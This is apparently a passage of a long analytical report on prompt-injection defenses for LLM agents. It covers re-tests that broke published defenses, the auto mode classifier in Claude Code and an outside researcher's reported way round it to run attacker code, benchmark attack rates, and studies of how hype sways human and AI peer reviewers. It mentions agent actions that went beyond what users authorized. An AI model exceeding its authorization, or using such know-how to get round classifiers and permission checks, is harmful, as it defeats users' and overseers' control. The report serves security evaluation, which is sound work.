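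Some of Nasr's co-authors had an interest in certain defenses holding up. Several work at Google DeepMind, and Model Armor is a Google product. Another, Sander Schulhoff, had published a guide to Prompt Sandwiching.

These interests matter less when an attack succeeds than when it fails. Anyone with access to the defense can run a published attack and see whether it works, but when a tester reports that an attack failed, readers have to trust that the tester tried hard. LaunchSafe's commercial interest is therefore a larger problem for its result on Progent than an interest in a rival defense is for the result on JBShield.

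### The value of a partial defense

The contest gives a rough idea of how much a beatable defense can still help against unskilled attackers. If 11.1% of submissions succeed, an attacker needs about nine attempts on average. At MELON's 0.4%, the average is 250. Sending 250 malicious emails to one company is slower and easier to notice than sending nine, but an expert who already has a working attack needs to send only one.

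The comparison uses only one task and one model, and MELON didn't help on every model. On GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, the rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it.

A defense's benefit also has to outweigh any loss in the agent's usefulness. PIGuard and ProtectAI stopped some attacks, but with them the agent completed only 39% of its tasks when running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who gives up almost half of an agent's usefulness will expect protection against more than beginners. Spotlighting barely reduces the number of tasks completed, so even a small benefit could justify it, provided that nobody gives the agent more access because of it.

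### Failed defenses and overclaims

A broken defense doesn't prove that its paper overclaimed. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their test was harder than any the original designers had set, and that the results are "not a correction of the original papers".

The designers of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had all run adaptive evaluations, as had DataSentinel's, so they had done what critics ask for, at least in outline. If they described their attacks fully and limited their conclusions to attackers of that strength, they were wrong about their defenses but did not overclaim. It is harder to clear JBShield of overclaiming, because readers could not judge how strong the adaptive attack behind its 0% result was.

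Two re-tests broke StruQ in different ways. Nasr and colleagues kept the designers' own test, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase, and won with a stronger attack, which is a failure of the defense. Jia and colleagues changed the attacker's request and showed that an existing attack, not tailored to StruQ, then worked. The designers could have discovered this themselves, so a general claim to stop prompt injection went beyond their evidence from the start.

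The image defense's 60% accuracy figure is faulty evidence rather than overclaiming. A reviewer could have used the gray square argument to reject the figure without running any code.

MELON's title calls it a "provable defense" against indirect prompt injection, yet attacks on it succeeded in up to 95% of cases. If the theorem is correct, either the tested system didn't meet the theorem's assumptions or the theorem covers less than the title suggests. Either way, a reader could have found the overclaim by comparing the title with the theorem before anyone attacked the defense.

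## Deployed products: reported figures and later findings

Most of the defenses in those re-tests were research methods. Companies publish similar figures for products in daily use, and outsiders sometimes check them. One well-documented case is auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Auto mode and its early figures

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its original default setting requires the user's approval for each such action, and users approve nearly all of them. Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with automatic checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from early 2026, describes two layers of checks. A probe scans what the agent reads, such as a web page, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A language model classifier then evaluates each risky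 action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the outside text, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly.

The probe is an in-band defense. The classifier is harder to categorize because it checks actions from outside the agent but uses learned judgment instead of a fixed rule.

Anthropic reported modest early figures for its auto mode classifier, which missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" and warned that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 8% and 30%.

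### The zero and the outside finding

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the rival product Codex with Codex's automatic review.

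Anthropic's staff made broader claims. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu, who had told him a month earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for an agent that holds private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison, who also coined "prompt injection", replied that he would like more independent confirmation. The announcement was more careful, and near its end Anthropic wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

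On August 26, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs, based on samples of five.

According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning that it did not treat the finding as a vulnerability to fix. The best-known wording of Anthropic's reply is Rehberger's paraphrase, reported in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, that auto mode is a convenience that relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". The Next Web found no public response from Anthropic. The two accounts differ on who said that the real protection is to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network access. Crosley attributes this to Anthropic, and The Next Web to Rehberger.

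In early September Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, for example by excluding some ways of fetching cloud credentials. Crosley points out that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. It added this news to its August announcement, which still includes the figure of zero and does not mention Rehberger.

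Rehberger thinks the zero and the reply are mixed messages. Crosley thinks the reply was honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. The sentence about the 720 attempts is accurate, and the reply is consistent with the caveat in the announcement. Wu's remark is an overclaim even without Rehberger's finding, because Anthropic published contrary evidence in the same announcement. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

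Anthropic argued for the new default mainly by comparing auto mode with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, showed each one a clearly dangerous command to approve or reject. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Still, the gap is large, and it supports a claim that auto mode is safer than approving commands out of habit, which could be true even if the classifier cannot stop a determined attacker.

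### What the 720 attempts tested

The commissioned test provides little evidence about auto mode. With auto mode and all other permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be due to chance. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test of the newer models used a fixed set of attacks, like the static evaluations common in research papers.

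A browser test provides better evidence that auto mode helps. Anthropic reported it in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results released with the model in July 2026. Professional testers attacked the models in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 81 scenarios against the older Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. With auto mode, the counts were one and zero.

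Rehberger's attack was also of a different kind. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted by the attacker. A well-designed set of prompt injection scenarios could therefore contain nothing like it, even though the result is the same for a user whose computer runs the attacker's code.

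### How much a zero can rule out

Suppose each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 720 independent attempts, the bound is 0.42%. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, with the same attack in the same task each time, so the runs of one scenario are not independent. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be 4.1%.

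A standard correction covers the cases in between. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation *ρ* between them, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131, and the bound is about 2.3%.

Anthropic's other results suggest that successes cluster within scenarios. In a test of Opus 5 operating a computer through its graphical interface, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in one scenario. This would almost never happen if successes were independent. The 4% bound is therefore safer to quote for the commissioned test, though it reflects the small number of scenarios and is not an estimate of the true rate.

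Both bounds apply only to scenarios like the 72. If a new kind of attack works 70% of the time, an attacker who knows about it will use it every time, however rare it is among attacks in general.

Rehberger's samples are small too. Crosley lists three variants, which succeeded in three, three and four of five runs. The 95% interval is about 15% to 95% for three successes in five runs and about 28% to 99% for four. Both lower bounds are well above 4%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between his result and the zero. His percentages describe how reliably a finished attack worked, not how long such an attack takes to find or how many other attackers could find one. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

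### The number of attempts

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model, which Anthropic released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

The figures come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan built it from attacks in a public contest that worked against several models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* attributes the same figures to coding tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. This conflicts with the system card, where the Shade results for coding are much lower, at 0.3% to 0.7% with one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% with 200, depending on whether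 the model used extended reasoning.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

$$1-0.953^{10}\approx 38\%,\qquad 1-0.953^{100}\approx 99\%.$$

The figure for ten attempts is close to this calculation, but the figure for a hundred is far below it. The likely reason is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. If case *i* has its own success probability *pᵢ*, and *p̄* is the average over *N* cases, then

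$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

and for more than one attempt the two sides are equal only if all the cases are equally hard. Extra attempts achieve nothing in a case that always resists, and nothing new in a case that the attacker has already won.

The published figures fit well with a simple model in which the attacks never work in 37% of cases and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The expected success rates are then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Three data points can't confirm this model, and others would fit them too. If it were right, going beyond a hundred attempts with the same attacks would add almost nothing, but an attacker with new methods could still succeed in some of the remaining cases.

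The same results can look reassuring or worrying depending on whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario. In coding tests of Opus 5 with extended reasoning and without safeguards, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, or about a third. Probes that scan incoming text lowered these figures to 0.18% and 4 of 40.

The relevant unit depends on the attacker. Anthropic argues that most real attackers get fewer than 200 attempts at a known target, because they don't know the deployment's details and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is reasonable for an attack on one person, but anyone can put text on a public web page that many agents may read. At a success rate of 0.2% per reading, a page that 10,000 agents read would compromise about 20 of them on average.

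Results also vary by setting and model version. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted all of Shade's attacks on its use of a graphical interface, and Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported a success rate in the same kind of setting of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th (57.1% with safeguards). Attacks on that model never succeeded in a coding environment. The zero success rate against Opus 4.5 was a poor guide to the graphical interface results for Opus 4.6, though these figures don't show whether the attacks had improved or the model had become easier to attack.

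### Figures from several developers

Anthropic has since retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its newer models score at or near the maximum. It now uses the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. This benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table uses figures from the Opus 5 system card to show the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

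| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts, so this comparison is fairer than comparing figures from separate company reports. Claude ran without extra safeguards in the tests, while the other companies' public services may have included some, which if anything favors the competitors. But Anthropic helped develop the benchmark and published the comparison, which covers only 28 scenarios.

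The ranking also predates the current generation of models from OpenAI and Google. The newer figures for Gemini 4 Argon cited earlier come from a different, adaptive test, so they can't be added to the table. The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the defense discussed earlier, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which includes Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if buyers believe every model is vulnerable.

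### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attacks to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent. The post's most cited statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*, is that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI compared the problem to scams and social engineering, and said it was optimistic about continuing to reduce the real-world risk. The quoted statement is a forecast by people who know the problem well, not a proof, and it lowers expectations of OpenAI's own product.

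Anthropic also qualified its results in the Opus 4.5 system card, saying it presented them to show progress, "not to claim the problem is solved". It predicted that determined attackers with enough time would probably do better than the benchmark suggested. In the Opus 5 card, it warned that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

Those qualifications weakened as the results spread. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most robust "Opus-class" model. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet", without the restriction to one class. According to the system card, this was true on Gray Swan's benchmark, but without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better in both the coding and the browser tests. The Decoder went further with its headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, based on zero successful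 attacks in 129 scenarios. By the calculation above, that result is compatible with successful attacks in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "solved". It can mean that no attack works, or that attacks succeed too rarely to matter for a particular use. The second meaning requires stating what attack success rate is tolerable. A rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for an agent that summarizes public web pages but not for one that makes bank transfers.

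### Criticism of security vendors

Companies that build models publish such figures, and so do companies that sell guardrails for customers' models and automated tools that search those models for weaknesses. Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that the two products together make a misleading sales pitch. The vendor's attack tool finds harmful outputs, which alarms the customer, and the vendor then offers its guardrail as the remedy.

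He objects that the attack tools succeed against every current model. If every system fails a test, a buyer can't use it to judge whether one is worse than another, although the test can still expose a specific fault such as an overly broad permission. He also objects that vendors usually test guardrails on fixed prompts written to attack other models. As evidence he cites the re-test of twelve defenses, which he co-authored and which included commercial detectors.

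Schulhoff has a business interest of his own. He runs HackAPrompt, a platform for contests in attacking AI systems, and he ends the essay by advertising courses, private testing of AI systems and security advice. Customers who stop buying guardrails might spend the money on those services. He calls his account of the sales process somewhat speculative, and the industry insiders he quotes are anonymous. In February 2026 he added a note saying he had mischaracterized CaMeL and that the attack he described does not work against it.

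Other researchers have confirmed Schulhoff's criticism of static tests in published experiments. His conclusion that guardrails "don't work" is broader than his evidence. He acknowledges in the paper he co-authored that detectors have some use, and one safeguard in the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed stopped most of an informed attacker's attempts. Schulhoff doesn't count how many vendors rely on static tests or compare their advertised rates with independent results, so his essay can't establish how common misleading claims are.

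### From one case to a rate

The auto mode case has the same limitation. It proves that a vendor can report zero successes while a working attack exists, but not how often this happens. The case became known because the product is popular, the reported figure was striking, and a skilled researcher managed to attack it. Researchers who attack a product and fail rarely write about it, and many products have no published figure to compare with later findings.

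An estimate would require choosing the products before anyone knew the results and having the same outside testers spend the same effort on each. Programs that pay outsiders for successful attacks could supply part of this information. Anthropic has run one in which participants attack its latest model directly, and it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the system card. If companies reported the number of participants and failed attempts as well as successes, readers could tell whether a lack of findings meant that many people had tried and failed or that few had tried.

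## Experiments on readers and reviewers: whether presentation changes judgment

According to the incentive account of overclaiming, researchers and companies inflate their papers because they benefit from it. The account has three steps. First, an impressive name, a theorem with little content or a confident abstract raises readers' opinion of a defense. Second, that higher opinion brings rewards, such as a place at a leading conference, that outweigh the penalty for getting caught. Third, authors respond to those rewards, either deliberately or by imitating papers that succeeded. Most of the available experiments test only the first step, and none of them varied the presentation of a security paper and showed it to human security reviewers.

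### Irrelevant mathematics

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applicants. One of the two, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

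$$T_{PP}=T_0-fT_0d_f^2-fT_Pd_f.$$

Eriksson had taken the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and nothing in either abstract corresponded to its symbols. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points the equation added, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Points added | 95% interval |
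|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Most people who review machine learning papers have degrees in the fields in the top row, where the equation had no detectable effect. A small effect remains possible, since the interval for that group extends to 3.3 points. The experiment therefore supports the first step of the incentive account for readers in general, but not for the reviewers of defense papers. It also doesn't support the advice Lipton heard as a student, that a paper needed more equations to get through review. Eriksson's abstract lists medicine among the fields without the effect too, but the 16 participants from that field are too few to tell.

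How far the exception applies to reviewers of defense papers depends on its cause. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation, but he did not test this. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100, so experience of reading research didn't help. If people resist the effect because they understand the particular mathematics, a reviewer trained in deep learning may have little protection when a defense paper uses type theory or temporal logic. Eriksson's equation was also nonsense in its context, whereas a theorem in a defense paper is usually on topic and often correct, so its weaknesses are harder to spot.

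### Spin in medical abstracts

Experts can be swayed by wording in their own field. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues chose published cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstract's conclusion made the treatment sound beneficial. They rewrote each abstract to remove this spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other. The clinicians had written trial reports, served as trial investigators or reviewed grants, so they knew how to read such abstracts.

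Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35), about a quarter of a standard deviation and close to the overall effect in Eriksson's experiment. But they also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, and they did not consider the study more important. A security reviewer who reacted the same way would overestimate the defense but trust the paper less, so spin could raise or lower the paper's chance of acceptance. Spin also made the clinicians more interested in reading the full article, which would benefit authors even if it did not impress reviewers.

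The clinicians saw only an abstract, while a reviewer can check the conclusion against the results table in the full paper. The trial is therefore a better guide to how engineers and journalists read defense papers than to how reviewers do. People outside the profession may be easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, spin raised patients' and caregivers' ratings of a treatment by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, although news stories and abstracts are not directly comparable.

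### How security reviewers describe their work

*Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people who had served on the program committees of leading security conferences. Asked how they evaluate a paper, 19 mentioned novelty, 9 correctness, 6 the quality of the writing, and only 2 whether the contributions are valid and support the claims. Several said novelty is a matter of judgment. A new name and new notation are easy ways to make a method look new, but the interviews don't show whether this misleads reviewers.

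The same reviewers listed 52 red flags that can get a paper rejected, including over-claiming, misleading titles, unsupported claims and a missing attack model. So reviewers say they punish inflation, which counts against the second step of the incentive account. Both findings come from open questions, so a reviewer who did not mention checking claims may still check them. People are also unlikely to report that an impressive name sways them, even if it does.

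The penalty for overclaiming may be small in practice. Reviewers told Soneji and colleagues that decisions are fairly consistent for very good and very bad papers but seem random for those in between, and that authors can resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere almost unchanged until they get lucky. If a middling paper had a 30% chance at each of the four leading security conferences and the decisions were independent, it would have a 76% chance of getting into at least one. A reviewer who objected to an overclaim in such a paper would mostly delay its publication.

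Four of the reviewers also said they often give only high-level reviews of papers outside their main area because they can't learn the literature in time. A defense paper with its own formal language is likely to reach such reviewers.

### Promotion and judgments of novelty

Reviewers value novelty highly, so it matters whether authors can persuade them that a paper is novel. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications*, a journal that publishes its reviews. They measured how much of each introduction promotes the paper's contributions and how favorably reviewers wrote about the paper's novelty. As an independent measure of novelty, they calculated how unusual each paper's combination of cited journals was.

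Among the most novel third of the papers, those with more promotional words received more favorable comments. The other two thirds showed no significant relationship. Even for the most novel papers, promotion, field, year and number of authors together explained only about 1.3% of the variation in reviewers' comments. Among papers of middling novelty, reviewers disagreed more about those with more promotional words.

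Yang and Zhang conclude that excessive promotion "backfires" for less novel papers and lowers their ratings, but in their regression the estimated effects for those papers are slightly positive and not significant.

These results support the first step only weakly, at most. The study is observational, so strong work may have led both authors and reviewers to write more enthusiastically. It includes only accepted papers, so it can't show whether promotional language helped papers get published. It covers the natural sciences, where the norms for introductions differ from those in security.

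### AI reviewers

Language models now write many reviews, including reviews of defense papers, so the models' weaknesses matter too. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as written entirely by AI. Over half of all reviews showed some use of AI. ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use and held them responsible for their reviews.

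Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but the estimate is probably close. The detector marked none of ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. NeurIPS reports that audits of Pangram found a false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean fewer than 80 of the roughly 76,000 reviews were wrongly flagged. Reviews with more AI involvement also gave higher scores. Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers used the model to judge the paper for them, but lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI.

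Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how exaggeration affects an AI reviewer, though it was also one of the smallest. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, they had a language model write sentences that praised one paper's contribution without giving any data, and added them to the paper's abstract and conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each version five times from 0 to 100.

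| Version | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85, 85, 87, 87, 85 | 85.8 |
| With exaggeration | 85, 92, 92, 85, 88 | 88.4 |

The difference of 2.6 points is not statistically significant (95% interval about −2 to 7), and two of the five runs on the exaggerated version scored no higher than the lowest-scoring run on the original. More runs would narrow the interval but would still cover only one paper. Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that language models in general give higher scores to exaggerated papers, a much broader claim than this test can support.

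A far larger experiment found no such effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, exaggerated the novelty of 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and had GPT-4o review both versions. The overall score fell by an average of only 0.04 on a ten-point scale. However, the scores also barely reflected missing evidence. Removing important details of the method lowered the overall score by only 0.07 and left the soundness rating unchanged.

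The same researchers had GPT-4o act as a meta-reviewer, who reads the paper, the human reviews and the authors' reply before recommending a decision. Exaggeration raised the overall score by 0.08 to 0.47 points, depending on the instructions. Removing details of the method raised it by about as much (0.09 to 0.48), as did adding typing errors (0.06 to 0.47), so the increase is not evidence that exaggeration itself raises scores.

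The two AI reviewers in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* preferred text with unsupported qualifications. Some models may therefore rate overly cautious text higher than hyped text.

### Fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write complete papers about experiments that never happened. Each paper used one of five ways to impress reviewers, or all five. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers. The researchers set a strict acceptance threshold to match ICLR 2025, which accepted about 32% of submissions, and a looser one at which a real paper would have roughly an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

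| Emphasis of the fabricated paper | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one model raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
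| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The models accepted many worthless papers, but these figures don't show how much each kind of presentation contributed, because the experiment included no plainly written fabricated papers. Of everything tested in these experiments, the proof is most like the formal sections of defense papers, and papers with one did much worse than papers that reported extraordinary gains. But a reviewer who believes the reported numbers has good reason to prefer larger gains. The experiment is therefore mainly about fraud and only partly about overclaiming.

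The study's most useful finding for overclaiming is that the AI reviewers' criticisms had little effect on their scores. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave the paper an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of paper. Asking the models to look for fabrication did not solve this. In a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. If people who use AI reviewers rely on the score, a paper can avoid any penalty for an overclaim that the model pointed out.

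*BadScientist* also includes a proof that averaging several reviewers' scores reduces noise. The proof assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so it does not cover the paper's main finding, which is a weakness that all the reviewers share.

### Whether AI reviewers can judge the substance

Presentation matters less if a reviewer can recognize a flawed experiment. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using 1,099 research proposals extracted from ICLR submissions without their results. They labeled 641 proposals high in soundness and 458 low, based on the scores ICLR's reviewers had given the full papers. Twelve models then judged whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

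On average, the models approved 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals and 91.8% of the high-soundness ones. An approval therefore says little. In this collection, 58% of the proposals are sound, and by Bayes' rule the share among approved proposals is

$$\frac{0.583\times0.918}{0.583\times0.918+0.417\times0.740}\approx 63\%.$$

LLaMA 3.3 approved 98% of the low-soundness proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 about 72%, and GPT-5.4, the best at rejecting them, about 35%. A stricter prompt cut the average approval rate for these proposals to 19.9%, but the models then recognized only 36.2% of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

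The ICLR reviewers had seen results that the models had not, so Ho and colleagues also had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. GPT-5.4 did detect blatant faults. Its approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis.

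*SoundnessBench* mostly doesn't vary presentation, so it supports the incentive account only indirectly, by showing that many AI reviewers would miss the weak evidence behind an inflated claim. In a more direct side test, Ho and colleagues checked whether the models recognized famous papers by masking method names and other identifying phrases, which is close to replacing a name with McDermott's G0034. The overall results changed by about one percentage point, which suggests that names have little influence on AI reviewers on average. However, few of those methods are likely to have had names like "shield", and an average can hide opposite changes in individual papers.

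The newest models in these experiments, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are at least a generation behind the current ones, and the tests of exaggeration and fabrication used even older models. GPT-5.4's lead over the other models suggests that newer models may judge better, but only a new test could confirm it.

### From better ratings to inflated papers

Evidence about rewards comes mostly from outside security. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects findings on how publishing favors success. In one comparison, 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did. Journals commit to publishing Registered Reports before the results are known. This supports the second step, because positive results were much less common where authors didn't need them to get published. But authors choose the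 format and may use it for riskier ideas, so the comparison isn't an experiment. It also concerns which results get published, not how papers describe them.

Lee gives an example from machine learning that is closer to defense papers. In a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. A weak baseline makes a method look better than it is, much as an old, fixed attack does for a defense. The incentive account predicts this pattern, but authors who don't know the best traditional methods would produce it too.

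No experiment tests the third step, that authors inflate in response to rewards. The rise in promotional words is compatible with it but has other possible causes. The advice to Lipton is direct evidence that at least one experienced researcher thought equations impress reviewers. Such beliefs could be enough to produce inflation, because authors who expect a word like "armor" in the title to help will use it even if reviewers ignore it.

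Even a small advantage in review could make inflation common, without any author intending to mislead. Suppose that inflation raised a typical paper's standing by a quarter of a standard deviation, as in the spin trial, at a conference that accepts 30% of submissions. If scores follow a bell curve, the paper's chance of acceptance would rise to about 39%. If half of all submissions were inflated, they would make up about 57% of accepted papers. If each year's authors copied the mix accepted the year before and the advantage stayed the same, the inflated share of accepted papers would reach 79% after five rounds. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the advantage among security reviewers.

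### The missing experiment

Measuring that advantage would require a controlled experiment in which security reviewers read versions of the same defense paper that differ in the method's name or in whether they include the formal section. One version could call the method a shield and another could describe it plainly. To test the formalism, researchers could present the same rules and assumptions as a theorem in one version and in ordinary prose in the other. The evidence would have to be identical across versions, which it was not in the comparisons in *BadScientist*.

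Reviewers should list the attacks they expect the defense to stop as well as give a score, so that the experiment would show whether suggestive names mislead specialists. Recording each reviewer's background in formal methods would also show whether Eriksson's exception extends to people who have mathematical training but don't know the mathematics in the paper.

Recruitment would be the main difficulty. If each reviewer read two papers, one plain and one inflated, about 160 reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Eriksson's. Soneji and colleagues interviewed 21 of the 70 committee members they invited. At that rate, researchers would have to invite more than 500 people, nearly as many as the 585 who served on the leading security committees between 2015 and 2019. A conference that asked its own reviewers to take part could probably recruit a larger share of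 those it invited.

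## What a reader or reviewer can check

Readers can guard against being swayed by an impressive name or theorem, though nobody has measured how much either influences security reviewers. Some checks need only the paper and take about an hour. Others need the defense's code, and the most informative check needs a skilled attacker, who may work for weeks.

### Checks that need only the text

| Check | What a pass means | What a fail means |
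|---|---|---|
| Replace the method's name with a neutral code and reread the claims | The claims rest on something other than the name | Part of the claim came from the name, so ignore that part |
| Find the threat model | Readers can compare the assumed attacker with the ones they face | Nobody can tell which attacks would refute the claim |
| Match each strong word in the abstract and conclusion to a table or theorem | The result is as broad as the word | The word is an overclaim |
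| Look for utility and false positives | Readers can weigh the protection against its price | The agent may be safe only because it does little |
| Count the attempts and the independent scenarios | Readers can work out what the attack success rate rules out | A zero may come from a few attacks, or many similar ones |
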